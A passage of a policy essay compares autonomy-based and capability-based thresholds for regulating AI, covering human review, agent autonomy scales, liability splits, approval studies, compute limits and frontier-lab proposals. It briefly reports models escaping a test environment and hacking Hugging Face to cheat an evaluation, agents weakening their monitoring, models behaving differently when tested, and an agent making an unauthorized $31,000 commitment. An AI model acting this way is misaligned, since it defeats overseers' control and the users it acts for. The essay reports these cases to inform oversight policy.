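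Review by a few judges, then, is clearly worth having. But an autonomy threshold gives the same exemption to an employer whose reviewers resemble the best tenth of judges and to one whose reviewers resemble the rest. An inspector could tell the two employers apart by testing their reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong, and the same cases could be used to measure their performance. If a firm secretly added 100 wrong recommendations to the queue and its reviewers caught 5, it could hardly claim that a human was deciding. The paper also recommends that speed targets not penalize reviewers for overriding the software. Otherwise a bank can give its staff full authority to disagree and still penalize them for using it. The bank might then blame them for the mistakes they let through, which would make them another case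 of Elish's moral crumple zone.

Review may also work better after a complaint than before every decision. An applicant who contests a refusal can supply facts that the software never had, such as that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name. If 1 in 50 applicants contested their result, the invented bank could spend 15 minutes on each of the 40 cases with fewer than two full-time staff. Article 22 already gives people a right to this kind of review, but a bank that claims to have a human in every decision can deny that the article applies.

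### Clinical software that a doctor can check

American law on medical software sets a better condition for exempting a supervised system. The Food and Drug Administration regulates much medical software as a medical device, so a company may have to prove that its software is safe and effective before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must let them "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. It also must not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.

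Under this test, a company can't exempt an opaque program by having a doctor review its output. The company has to explain what information the software used, how the software reached its recommendation, and what its limits are. Under its guidance, the FDA also considers time, because a doctor in an emergency may not be able to check the reasoning before acting. To get this exemption, the dosing firm would have to change the software itself.

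The FDA used to expect exempt software to offer a doctor several options. Under guidance revised in January 2026, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Adding bad treatments to the list would serve no purpose, but a doctor who sees only one option can accept it without even the brief thought that choosing between several requires, so the quality of the explanation becomes more important.

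Reed and colleagues warn that a large language model will produce a plausible account of its reasoning that may have no connection to how it reached the answer. A doctor could read and agree with this account without reviewing the real basis for the recommendation. It would be safer to give the doctor the patient's data and the medical evidence so they can check whether the recommendation follows.

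The test may also discourage some good software. A company might choose a simpler, easily explained model over a more accurate but opaque one to avoid the FDA's review. That could still be worthwhile if doctors corrected enough of the simpler model's mistakes. If they did not, patients would be better off with the opaque model after the FDA had tested it.

The exemption depends on what the company designs its software to do, not on how a hospital later uses it. The dosing firm could qualify by explaining every recommendation clearly, even if a hospital then gave one pharmacist several hundred of those explanations to read in an hour.

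## Proposals to regulate AI agents by level of autonomy

A simple test of whether a human was involved works poorly for AI agents, because an agent may take hundreds of actions in a single task and its user may approve only a few of them. Several researchers have proposed to grade agents on a scale of autonomy, as SAE International does with cars, and to base duties or liability on the grade.

A scale of autonomy also avoids the need to define an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's covers those in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Some existing rules exclude agents altogether. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that American banking regulators excluded them from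 guidance on model risk management in April 2026.

### Five roles for the user

Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington set out a scale that grades an agent by the role left to its user. Several later frameworks borrow this scale.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Microsoft Copilot |
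| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback while the agent plans and does most of the work | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Devin |
| 5 | Observer | Reads a log and can only switch the agent off | The AI Scientist |

To show that developers can choose the level, they imagine one agent with the same model, tools and abilities at every level. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user decides to search the web and the agent suggests what to type. At level 4 the agent picks the sources and the data, and stops only to ask for a password or confirm the report's format. At level 5 it delivers the finished report.

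If that is right, an agent's level reveals little about how much harm it could do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept this in one case. A company's safety framework might rate a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself as more dangerous than a level 4 agent that can't. But they consider the risks similar if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to earn money.

They still think certifying the level would be useful. An autonomy certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, with an "autonomy case", an argument, supported by evidence, that the agent will not exceed the level claimed. The body would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment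 would require a renewal.

They suggest first testing the agent without help from a user. If it succeeds on enough tasks, it is at level 5. If it fails, the tester repeats the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and so on until it succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This procedure partly measures capability, which the authors wanted to keep separate from autonomy. Suppose an incompetent agent never asks permission and regularly deletes the wrong files. It would succeed only when a person took over much of the work, so the test would place it at level 1 or 2, although in use it would act without asking. A record of how often the agent acted before consulting anyone would be better evidence. The scale also counts another AI agent as a possible user, so an agent could hold a level 4 certificate with no human involved if a second agent approved its every action.

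### Moving liability from the user to the developer

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from a European think tank, proposes using autonomy levels to help decide who pays for harm. It draws on British vehicle law, under which the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for how it drives while it is driving itself. An insurer compensates victims and can then recover the money from the company responsible. By analogy, users would bear most of the liability for agents at levels 1 and 2, responsibility would begin to shift away from them at levels 3 and 4, and developers would bear more of it at level 5.

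The brief's levels differ slightly from those in the table because they also depend on how broad the agent's tasks are and which outside systems it can reach. An agent could therefore be at level 4 on one scale and level 3 on the other, and a court would have to resolve that difference before it could apply either scale.

Under this proposal, more autonomy would cost the developer more, so a developer could not escape liability by giving up control, as the dosing firm did when the law exempted unsupervised software. The danger is that the proposal would instead reward developers for adding a nominal supervisor. Interface says developers might prefer level 3 or 4 agents with control points, such as user approval of payments, and counts this as an advantage, but it is one only if users check the payments.

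The brief also warns that users who expect to be "off the hook" at level 5 may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, and it calls for both sides to keep some liability. It acknowledges that there is little evidence yet on how the British rules work, and that Britain authorizes self-driving vehicles before they go on the road, whereas nobody authorizes agents.

### A payment to the wrong account

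Suppose a small company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A fraudster emails an invoice in a regular supplier's name, with new bank details. The agent pays it, and the company loses $40,000. If the agent runs at the approver level, the owner clicked "approve" on a prompt that showed the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number. If it runs at the observer level, the owner finds the payment in a log the next morning.

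Interface does not say how large each party's share should be, so the percentages here are invented.

| Who pays | Approver level | Observer level |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | $30,000 (75%) | $8,000 (20%) |
| Developer | $10,000 (25%) | $32,000 (80%) |

If the agent was running at the approver level, the owner would save $22,000 by persuading a court that it was at the observer level. The owner could argue that the approval meant nothing because the prompt left out the one detail that was wrong. If the agent was running at the observer level, the developer would save the same amount by showing that the owner could have turned approvals on or had approved this supplier in advance.

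*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a similar real incident reported by the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organizers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

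Yao would ask whether the interface gave the user "a meaningful chance to verify" a large commitment before the agent made it. Heyneman had no such chance, if the report is accurate. The owner who saw no account number had very little chance to verify, so the developer should bear much of that loss even though the log contains an approval. *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly concludes that when agents create other agents, a developer whose design hides the new agents' actions from users can't blame those users for failing to intervene.

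The two liability proposals can conflict at the observer level. Interface would generally reduce the owner's share of liability because the owner has less control. Yao would sometimes increase it, because an owner who knowingly switched the agent to autonomous mode after a specific warning chose to give up control. Which rule is fairer depends on who set the level. The user of an agent can often raise its level, whereas a passenger cannot turn an ordinary British car into a self-driving one, because a manufacturer has to build it and the government has to authorize it. Interface's rule therefore suits an agent that a developer sells only at the observer level, and Yao's suits one that the user moved there.

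### Levels that change during use

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can press Shift+Tab to change how much the agent does without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. In August 2026 the company began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, the user isn't asked about each action. A classifier checks it instead and blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

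A session can therefore move between something like the observer level and the approver level without anyone choosing the change. A certificate stating the product's maximum level would be accurate, but a court could not use it to establish who was checking payments at 3 a.m. on the night of the loss, as it could with a reliable log. Yao proposes requiring developers to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, approvals and permissions, and letting courts draw conclusions against a developer whose records are missing.

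Even a properly maintained autonomy setting may be misleading, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to keep them under control.

### How people supervise agents now

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that many people click without reading. The figure alone can't show that, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to its individual steps.

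To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the classifier had let through.

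The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped a disk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its classifier outperforms people. Its data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

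People did better in another experiment, though still not well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants approved between 40% and 67% of the prompts in which an agent was overreaching, depending on the permission system. Those who had written their own rules for the agent approved the largest share, although the rules also affected which prompts they saw. Whether people catch 14% of bad actions or 60% probably depends on how clearly a prompt reveals the problem and how many harmless prompts came before it.

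Some supervisors miss defects even when they actively check an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected the output, but often never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on tasks where they found most defects and on tasks where they found few. A record of their activity would have made them look like good supervisors. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), part of the difficulty is that users have to pursue their own goal and judge the safety of each step at the same time.

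Measurements across many products are more reassuring but less precise. In February 2026 Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions its customers' agents took had a human in the loop in some way, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, so there was less supervision where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and the company could not see everything its customers had built. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

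Applying the tester study's rates to the payment example illustrates how nominal approval could weaken the developer's incentives. Suppose the agent attempts 100 wrong transfers of $40,000 a year across all its customers, and the developer could build an automatic check that stops 89% of them. At the observer level, the check would prevent 89 losses and save the developer $32,000 on each, or about $2.8 million. At the approver level, users already catch 14 of the 100, so the check would prevent about 77 losses and save the developer only $10,000 on each, or less than $0.8 million. The approval prompt would catch 14 errors but reduce the developer's financial incentive to build the check by nearly three quarters. The rates come from coding commands rather than bank transfers, and the liability shares are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact figures.

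One person may also supervise several agents. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open at once and says he will "just check in when I need to". If four agents each asked for approval every two minutes, he would face a prompt every 30 seconds. Each agent's certificate would be the same whether he was supervising one agent or forty. He sensibly reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams, but he decides this action by action, and no autonomy level reflects it.

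### Grading the supervision that actually happens

Defenders of autonomy levels can answer much of this criticism by basing an agent's level on what people do rather than on what its settings require. Hsu, a former head of the American regulator of national banks, and colleagues propose this in a working draft for the industry group MLCommons. Their tier T2 requires a person to approve every material action. If the approval log shows that people accept proposals by reflex, the agent moves to T3, where agents handle the whole task and ask for help only when they are uncertain or meet a defined hazard.

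A bank would have to show how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen shows them what an action will affect. It would also plant errors among the real proposals, as an inspector could do with hiring or lending reviewers, and block them before they take effect. The planted errors are the most useful part because a developer can lengthen review times by disabling the "approve" button for ten seconds, but can't easily fake a reviewer catching a wrong account number.

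This would greatly weaken the incentive to add a nominal approver if the tests are honest. At the draft's lower two levels of assurance, the bank describes or tests its own agents, and an independent assessor is involved only at the third. Testing every agent would also be expensive. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a single internal platform. Hsu and colleagues would therefore also certify the platform if its software prevents any agent from exceeding a stated tier without passing a defined check.

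Better approval prompts might also help. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major agent platforms are moving beyond a choice between approving and rejecting. Amazon's, for example, can return control to a person, who can change the details of an action before it happens. In the payment example, the developer could require the owner to enter the supplier's account number from an earlier invoice, so that the owner couldn't approve the payment by reflex.

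The other defence is that duties should follow control, and that levels are a rough guide to who has it. This argument fits agents better than dosing software, because control of an agent moves between its developer and its user. The developer decides what the prompt shows and whether there is a spending cap, while the user decides which accounts to connect and when to stop watching. A court that assigned the loss according to those decisions would reach sensible results at either level. But it would use the level only as evidence of who had control, and the $22,000 reward for relabelling would largely disappear.

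### Separating capability from permission

Several frameworks from 2026 grade autonomy alongside other properties. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil rates what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what it is permitted to do from A1 to A5. The agent's capability rating sets its maximum permission level, which the company then lowers until the risk is acceptable.

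One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and carry out the whole repair, but a person has to approve consequential actions because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could complete analytical tasks and act on them, but ExxonMobil lets it only advise because nobody can undo installing the wrong equipment down a well. Both run one level of autonomy below what they are capable of. The paper shows that a company can give a system less autonomy than it is capable of, but it does not show that the remaining human checks work, because it does not measure how often the engineers catch bad advice.

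Capping a system's autonomy by its capability also produces an odd result. A model that only recognizes patterns is at C1 and may act only when a person calls on it. Yet much of the software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds does little more than recognize patterns, and Hsu and colleagues put such software in T4, their most autonomous tier, because it can act only within preset rules. Banks run it without a person because its job is narrow and no human could keep up, and a general rating of its intelligence captures neither reason.

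The type of action may be a better guide. Hsu and colleagues list twelve types, from reading data to moving money and creating other agents, and rank them mainly by how easily someone can reverse them. On that ranking alone, an agent that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval is riskier than a fully autonomous agent that can only read. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* likewise treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorizes it. At both levels of autonomy, a one-day delay on payments to new accounts would have given the company a chance to recover its $40,000.

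*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) combines the five user roles with twelve other ratings, including reversibility, access to sensitive data and the number of people an error could affect. An agent is high-risk if it is at level 5 or if any one rating is high. The payment agent would be high-risk because its transfers are irreversible, so its developer could not reach a lower tier by adding an approval button. But long-term memory also counts as a high rating, so a note-taking assistant that remembers last month's meetings would be in the same tier. If too many agents are high-risk, a company can no longer use the tier to decide which ones to review first.

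*ARC*, the unrelated proposal for robots, would grant a robot autonomy based on its record under supervision. Each permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. In the proposal's example for a care institution, a robot qualifies for conditional autonomy after at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. A robot automatically loses a level if its record worsens.

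Earned permission is attractive because it rests on experience in the place where the machine will work. But an operator can keep interventions low by using a supervisor who rarely watches. California's old reporting rule had a similar problem, since cautious test drivers made driving software look worse. The proposal also requires a record free of unresolved serious incidents, which would expose some bad supervision, but only after a near miss or an injury. Planting errors during the 400 hours would show whether interventions were low because the robot was working well or because nobody was watching.

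## Thresholds based on what a system can do

Planting errors can reveal whether people are supervising an AI system properly, but someone has to keep doing it as long as the system is in use. A capability threshold avoids this work because it doesn't depend on supervision. Duties begin once a system can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon.

### From a dangerous ability to a duty

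AI companies already set such thresholds in their own safety frameworks. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers name dangerous capabilities in advance, test their models for them, and use the results in decisions about developing or releasing a model.

In one type of test, novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps in making a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Suppose 10% succeed without the model and 35% succeed with it, an increase of 25 percentage points. The test measures only the increase, so people have to choose how large an increase should trigger precautions. If the company has set that threshold at 20 points, it has to take the precautions it promised, such as tighter security or a delayed release.

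In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it might be able to carry out sophisticated attacks by itself. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. A month earlier, it had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. The pause suggests that a capability threshold can change what a company does, although in this case OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and chose the response.

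### Being able to work alone and being allowed to

Safety frameworks often include a threshold for "autonomy", meaning the ability to complete tasks unaided. Testers measure how long a task an agent can complete, based on the time a human professional would need. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a professional four hours has a time horizon of four hours at 50% reliability. This result does not depend on what the agent's users allow it to do.

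Like ExxonMobil's systems, an agent can therefore have the ability to do a task without permission to act on its own. An autonomy threshold would separate a Claude Code session in which the user approves every command from one that runs unattended, while a capability threshold would treat them the same. A simple script that refunds every customer who complains has permission to act on its own but almost no ability.

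There are good reasons to regulate what a system can do before what it is permitted to do. A user can change an agent's permissions by pressing two keys, someone who steals a model can ignore them, and the models that broke into Hugging Face did not have permission to do so.

Some laws still mix up the two ideas. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, covers "catastrophic" risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. One danger it lists is a model committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A hacker who used the same model to do the same damage, carefully approving each step, would not fit that description. The word "meaningful" does make it harder for a developer to avoid the description by appointing a supervisor in name only.

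### Compute and revenue as stand-ins

Tests for dangerous abilities are expensive, and most of them need a finished model. Legislatures have therefore relied mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. A common rule of thumb for the main training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model that are active for each piece of text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion pieces of text needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can do this sum before training starts, so the law can impose duties before a dangerous model exists.

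The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses to society at large, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties are separate from the Act's risk classes, which depend on how people use a system.

SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Developers of models above it must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers that exceed both a compute threshold like California's and the $500 million revenue threshold it is best known for. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*,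 a comparison of these laws.

Revenue is a sensible measure of whether a company can afford compliance, but a poor guide to danger. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the changes lawmakers made to address opposition included raising the revenue threshold and removing independent audits that would have started in 2030. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing could train a very dangerous model and stay below the threshold. A California proposal that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described in January would deal with this by also counting a company's valuation, the capital it has raised and its spending. It would leave the capability threshold to a new state commission.

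### Capable models below the line

Compute works as a stand-in for capability only while powerful models need a lot of it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published evidence that this is changing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI could do. Public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

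SB 53 counts later training as well as the first run, and so does Anthropic's figure, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, a participant, points out that "most" still allows for the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model, so outsiders cannot tell which models exceed the threshold.

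Take two very capable models that a company trains from scratch, one with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the other with 8 × 10²⁴. The three laws treat them differently:

| Law | Model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations | Model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered, unless the developer shows that it lacks high-impact capabilities | Covered only if the European Commission designates it |
| California's SB 53 | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
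| New York's RAISE Act | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |

The European rule works better, partly because its threshold is lower and partly because the threshold is only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as test results or the number of users. California's officials can't do this, so the developer of a model below 10²⁶ operations doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it or report an incident it causes, however capable the model is.

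A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, so Anthropic probably still has duties for its largest models. It also publishes risk reports that cover more than the law requires. A company whose models all stayed just below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53.

The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), it acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. Kaplan's disclosure is a harder case for the law because some of the models below the threshold were at the frontier. A state department must also recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but these take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

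None of this shows that Anthropic kept its compute low to avoid the law. Every developer wants to train good models cheaply, so compute becomes a worse stand-in for capability even if nobody is trying to avoid the threshold. Nesov guesses that new training methods in 2026 made each operation about three times as productive. If that is right, a model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations now needs 10²⁶. Two more improvements of the same size would bring it down to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, close to the European threshold. California could lower its threshold to keep up, but it would then also cover far less capable old models that used the same compute much less efficiently.

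Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

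A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on compute, because better training methods lower the loss and would bring a company to the limit sooner. But Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to do things like write code and solve science problems. A company could stop just short of the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model a much better hacker. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, because loss on ordinary prose is very different from loss on computer code.

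### What happens to the nominal supervisor

A capability threshold removes the reward for adding a nominal supervisor. Suppose the legislature required the $5 million audit for any software able to set a patient's dose unaided. All three of the dosing firm's designs contain such software, so all would need the audit. Design A, with careful pharmacists, would earn $3 million; B, with one hurried pharmacist, $5 million; and C, with no pharmacist, $7 million. The firm would therefore build C. Patients would suffer 30 injuries, compared with 40 when the audit applied only to unsupervised systems, and fewer still if the auditors found faults that the firm then fixed.

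The drawback is that the firm also pays the full cost for A. Under the autonomy threshold, the firm built A when it also owed $0.1 million for each injury. Under the capability threshold with the same liability, it would earn 2 from A, 1 from B and 4 from C, so it would build C. The audit would have to prevent two thirds of C's injuries to make patients as safe as they were with A.

A rule based only on what a system can do gives firms no credit for good supervision, a working stop button, or a one-day delay on an agent's money transfers. The legislature could reduce the duty for firms that prove their system is controllable. If A were exempt, it would earn $8 million and the firm would choose it. But inspectors would then have to distinguish A from B, which the capability threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

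Capability thresholds give no credit for human review, which may be right for the most dangerous abilities. A model that can design a biological weapon is dangerous if someone steals it, because the thief can use it without that review. The lack of credit is harder to justify for ordinary business software, where the harm depends mainly on how a customer uses it.

### Tests that find too little

A developer that faces new duties if its model passes a test has a reason to test it less thoroughly. Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer network on 30% of its attempts, and the legal threshold is 50%. The model falls below the threshold if it gets one attempt at each network, but with ten independent attempts it succeeds at least once about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Both results are accurate, but a real attacker would probably make the ten attempts, so a rule that lets the developer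 choose the number leaves an important part of the test undefined.

Models may also do worse in a test than they could, sometimes because the testers have not found the right instructions or tools. Researchers have found that some models recognize tests and behave differently in them, so a developer can underestimate its model without meaning to. Success in a test shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it.

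The problem gets worse as models improve, because developers use tests mainly to show what a model cannot do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that tests hard enough to show this are running out. A model that solves 5 of 50 hard tasks is clearly limited, but once it solves 49, developers can no longer tell from the test whether its ability is slightly above what the hardest task requires or far beyond it. The article suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved, which would again show some of their limits, although a model that is bad at open mathematical problems might still be good at hacking.

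Legal duties to publish can help outsiders check the tests, but only if companies comply. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write, so a broken promise can be a violation, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

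The Hugging Face hack exposed another gap. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Companies generally have to report a loss of control only if it leads to injuries or damage, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the law. The hack showed that two models could escape and attack another company, which is the information a capability rule most depends on, but that ability alone did not trigger the reporting duty. OpenAI itself has since asked California to require monitoring for such incidents while companies are training and testing their models.

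California may go further. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) outlined recommendations under which the state, instead of each company, would set baseline standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and companies would need verified procedures for carrying it out. Companies would therefore have a duty to keep their systems controllable, so the proposal would cover some of what a pure capability threshold leaves out.

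### When risk is low because ability is low

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report examined three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low as of July 2026, up from very low in its previous report.

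Outside reviewers do not always accept such judgments. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research and development. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low.

A regulator also needs to know why a risk is low. The model may be too weak to do much harm, or the safeguards may be good enough to prevent it.

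The difference matters once the model improves. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model would try to do something catastrophic, a 1% chance that it would be able to if it tried, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop an attempt it was able to carry out. The overall risk is 0.05%. If a stronger model would be able to do it half the time, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 2.5%, with the same safeguards. To get back to 0.05%, the company would have to cut the safeguards' failure rate from 50% to 1%.

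As a model improves, its developer can therefore no longer argue that it is too weak to do much harm. The developer then needs good safeguards at once, but they take time to build. OpenAI described its new security measures as a cause of "great cost and delays to frontier research". If a dangerous ability doubled every six months and safeguards took six months to prepare, the threshold would have to be set at half the dangerous level for the safeguards to be ready in time.

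A developer can correctly conclude that its model is safe enough and still have a weak argument for that conclusion. A regulator who sees only the conclusion will not know how soon it will stop being true.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough. In November he proposed a stronger federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists its five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own, more capable successors), and measures to pace the frontier of AI. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

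Most of these duties would apply however closely people supervised a model, so a company could not avoid them by appointing a nominal supervisor. The speed limit needs careful wording, however. California's recommendations would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as an AI model designing its successor "without human input". A company could keep one researcher to approve each design and say that it had human input, which would repeat the problem of the hurried pharmacist where it could do the most damage.

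The waiting period avoids this because it depends on how much stronger the new model is. A measure of degree would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. A legal threshold could use the oversight figure to give credit for control, if outsiders can check the figure.

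Critics suspect that the plan would protect the companies that can already afford it. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about OpenAI's similar request in California, argued that smaller competitors may be unable to absorb the cost of stricter rules.

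The argument has force because much of the cost is fixed. If testing and security cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), they would take 1% of revenue at a company that earns $5 billion and 10% at one that earns $500 million. A revenue threshold protects companies below it, but a company that crosses it faces a sudden jump in costs. A public testing body or a duty that grows gradually with revenue would reduce both problems. Exempting small companies entirely would be hard to defend now that powerful models need less compute.

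Whether the waiting period favours incumbents depends on what "much stronger" means. If it means much stronger than the best model in the world, only the leader would have to wait, and its rivals could catch up. If it means much stronger than the same company's previous model, a small company making rapid progress would have to wait too. The first definition would burden Anthropic more than most companies. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to read the details closely, but it doesn't show that the duties are useless, and critics who oppose all of them also have commercial interests.

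The other objection is that capability is too hard to measure. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track for the role governments and companies expect of them. Evaluators inside a company should do better than outsiders, since they can see failed experiments and internal logs, but they may still struggle to interpret what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so METR could state its main conclusions without being able to show the public why it had reached them.

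Congress could require that a government agency see the unredacted evidence, while still keeping trade secrets from rivals. The political prospects are uncertain. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have called for legislation and that their party will control both houses from January 2027, but that the White House may resist.

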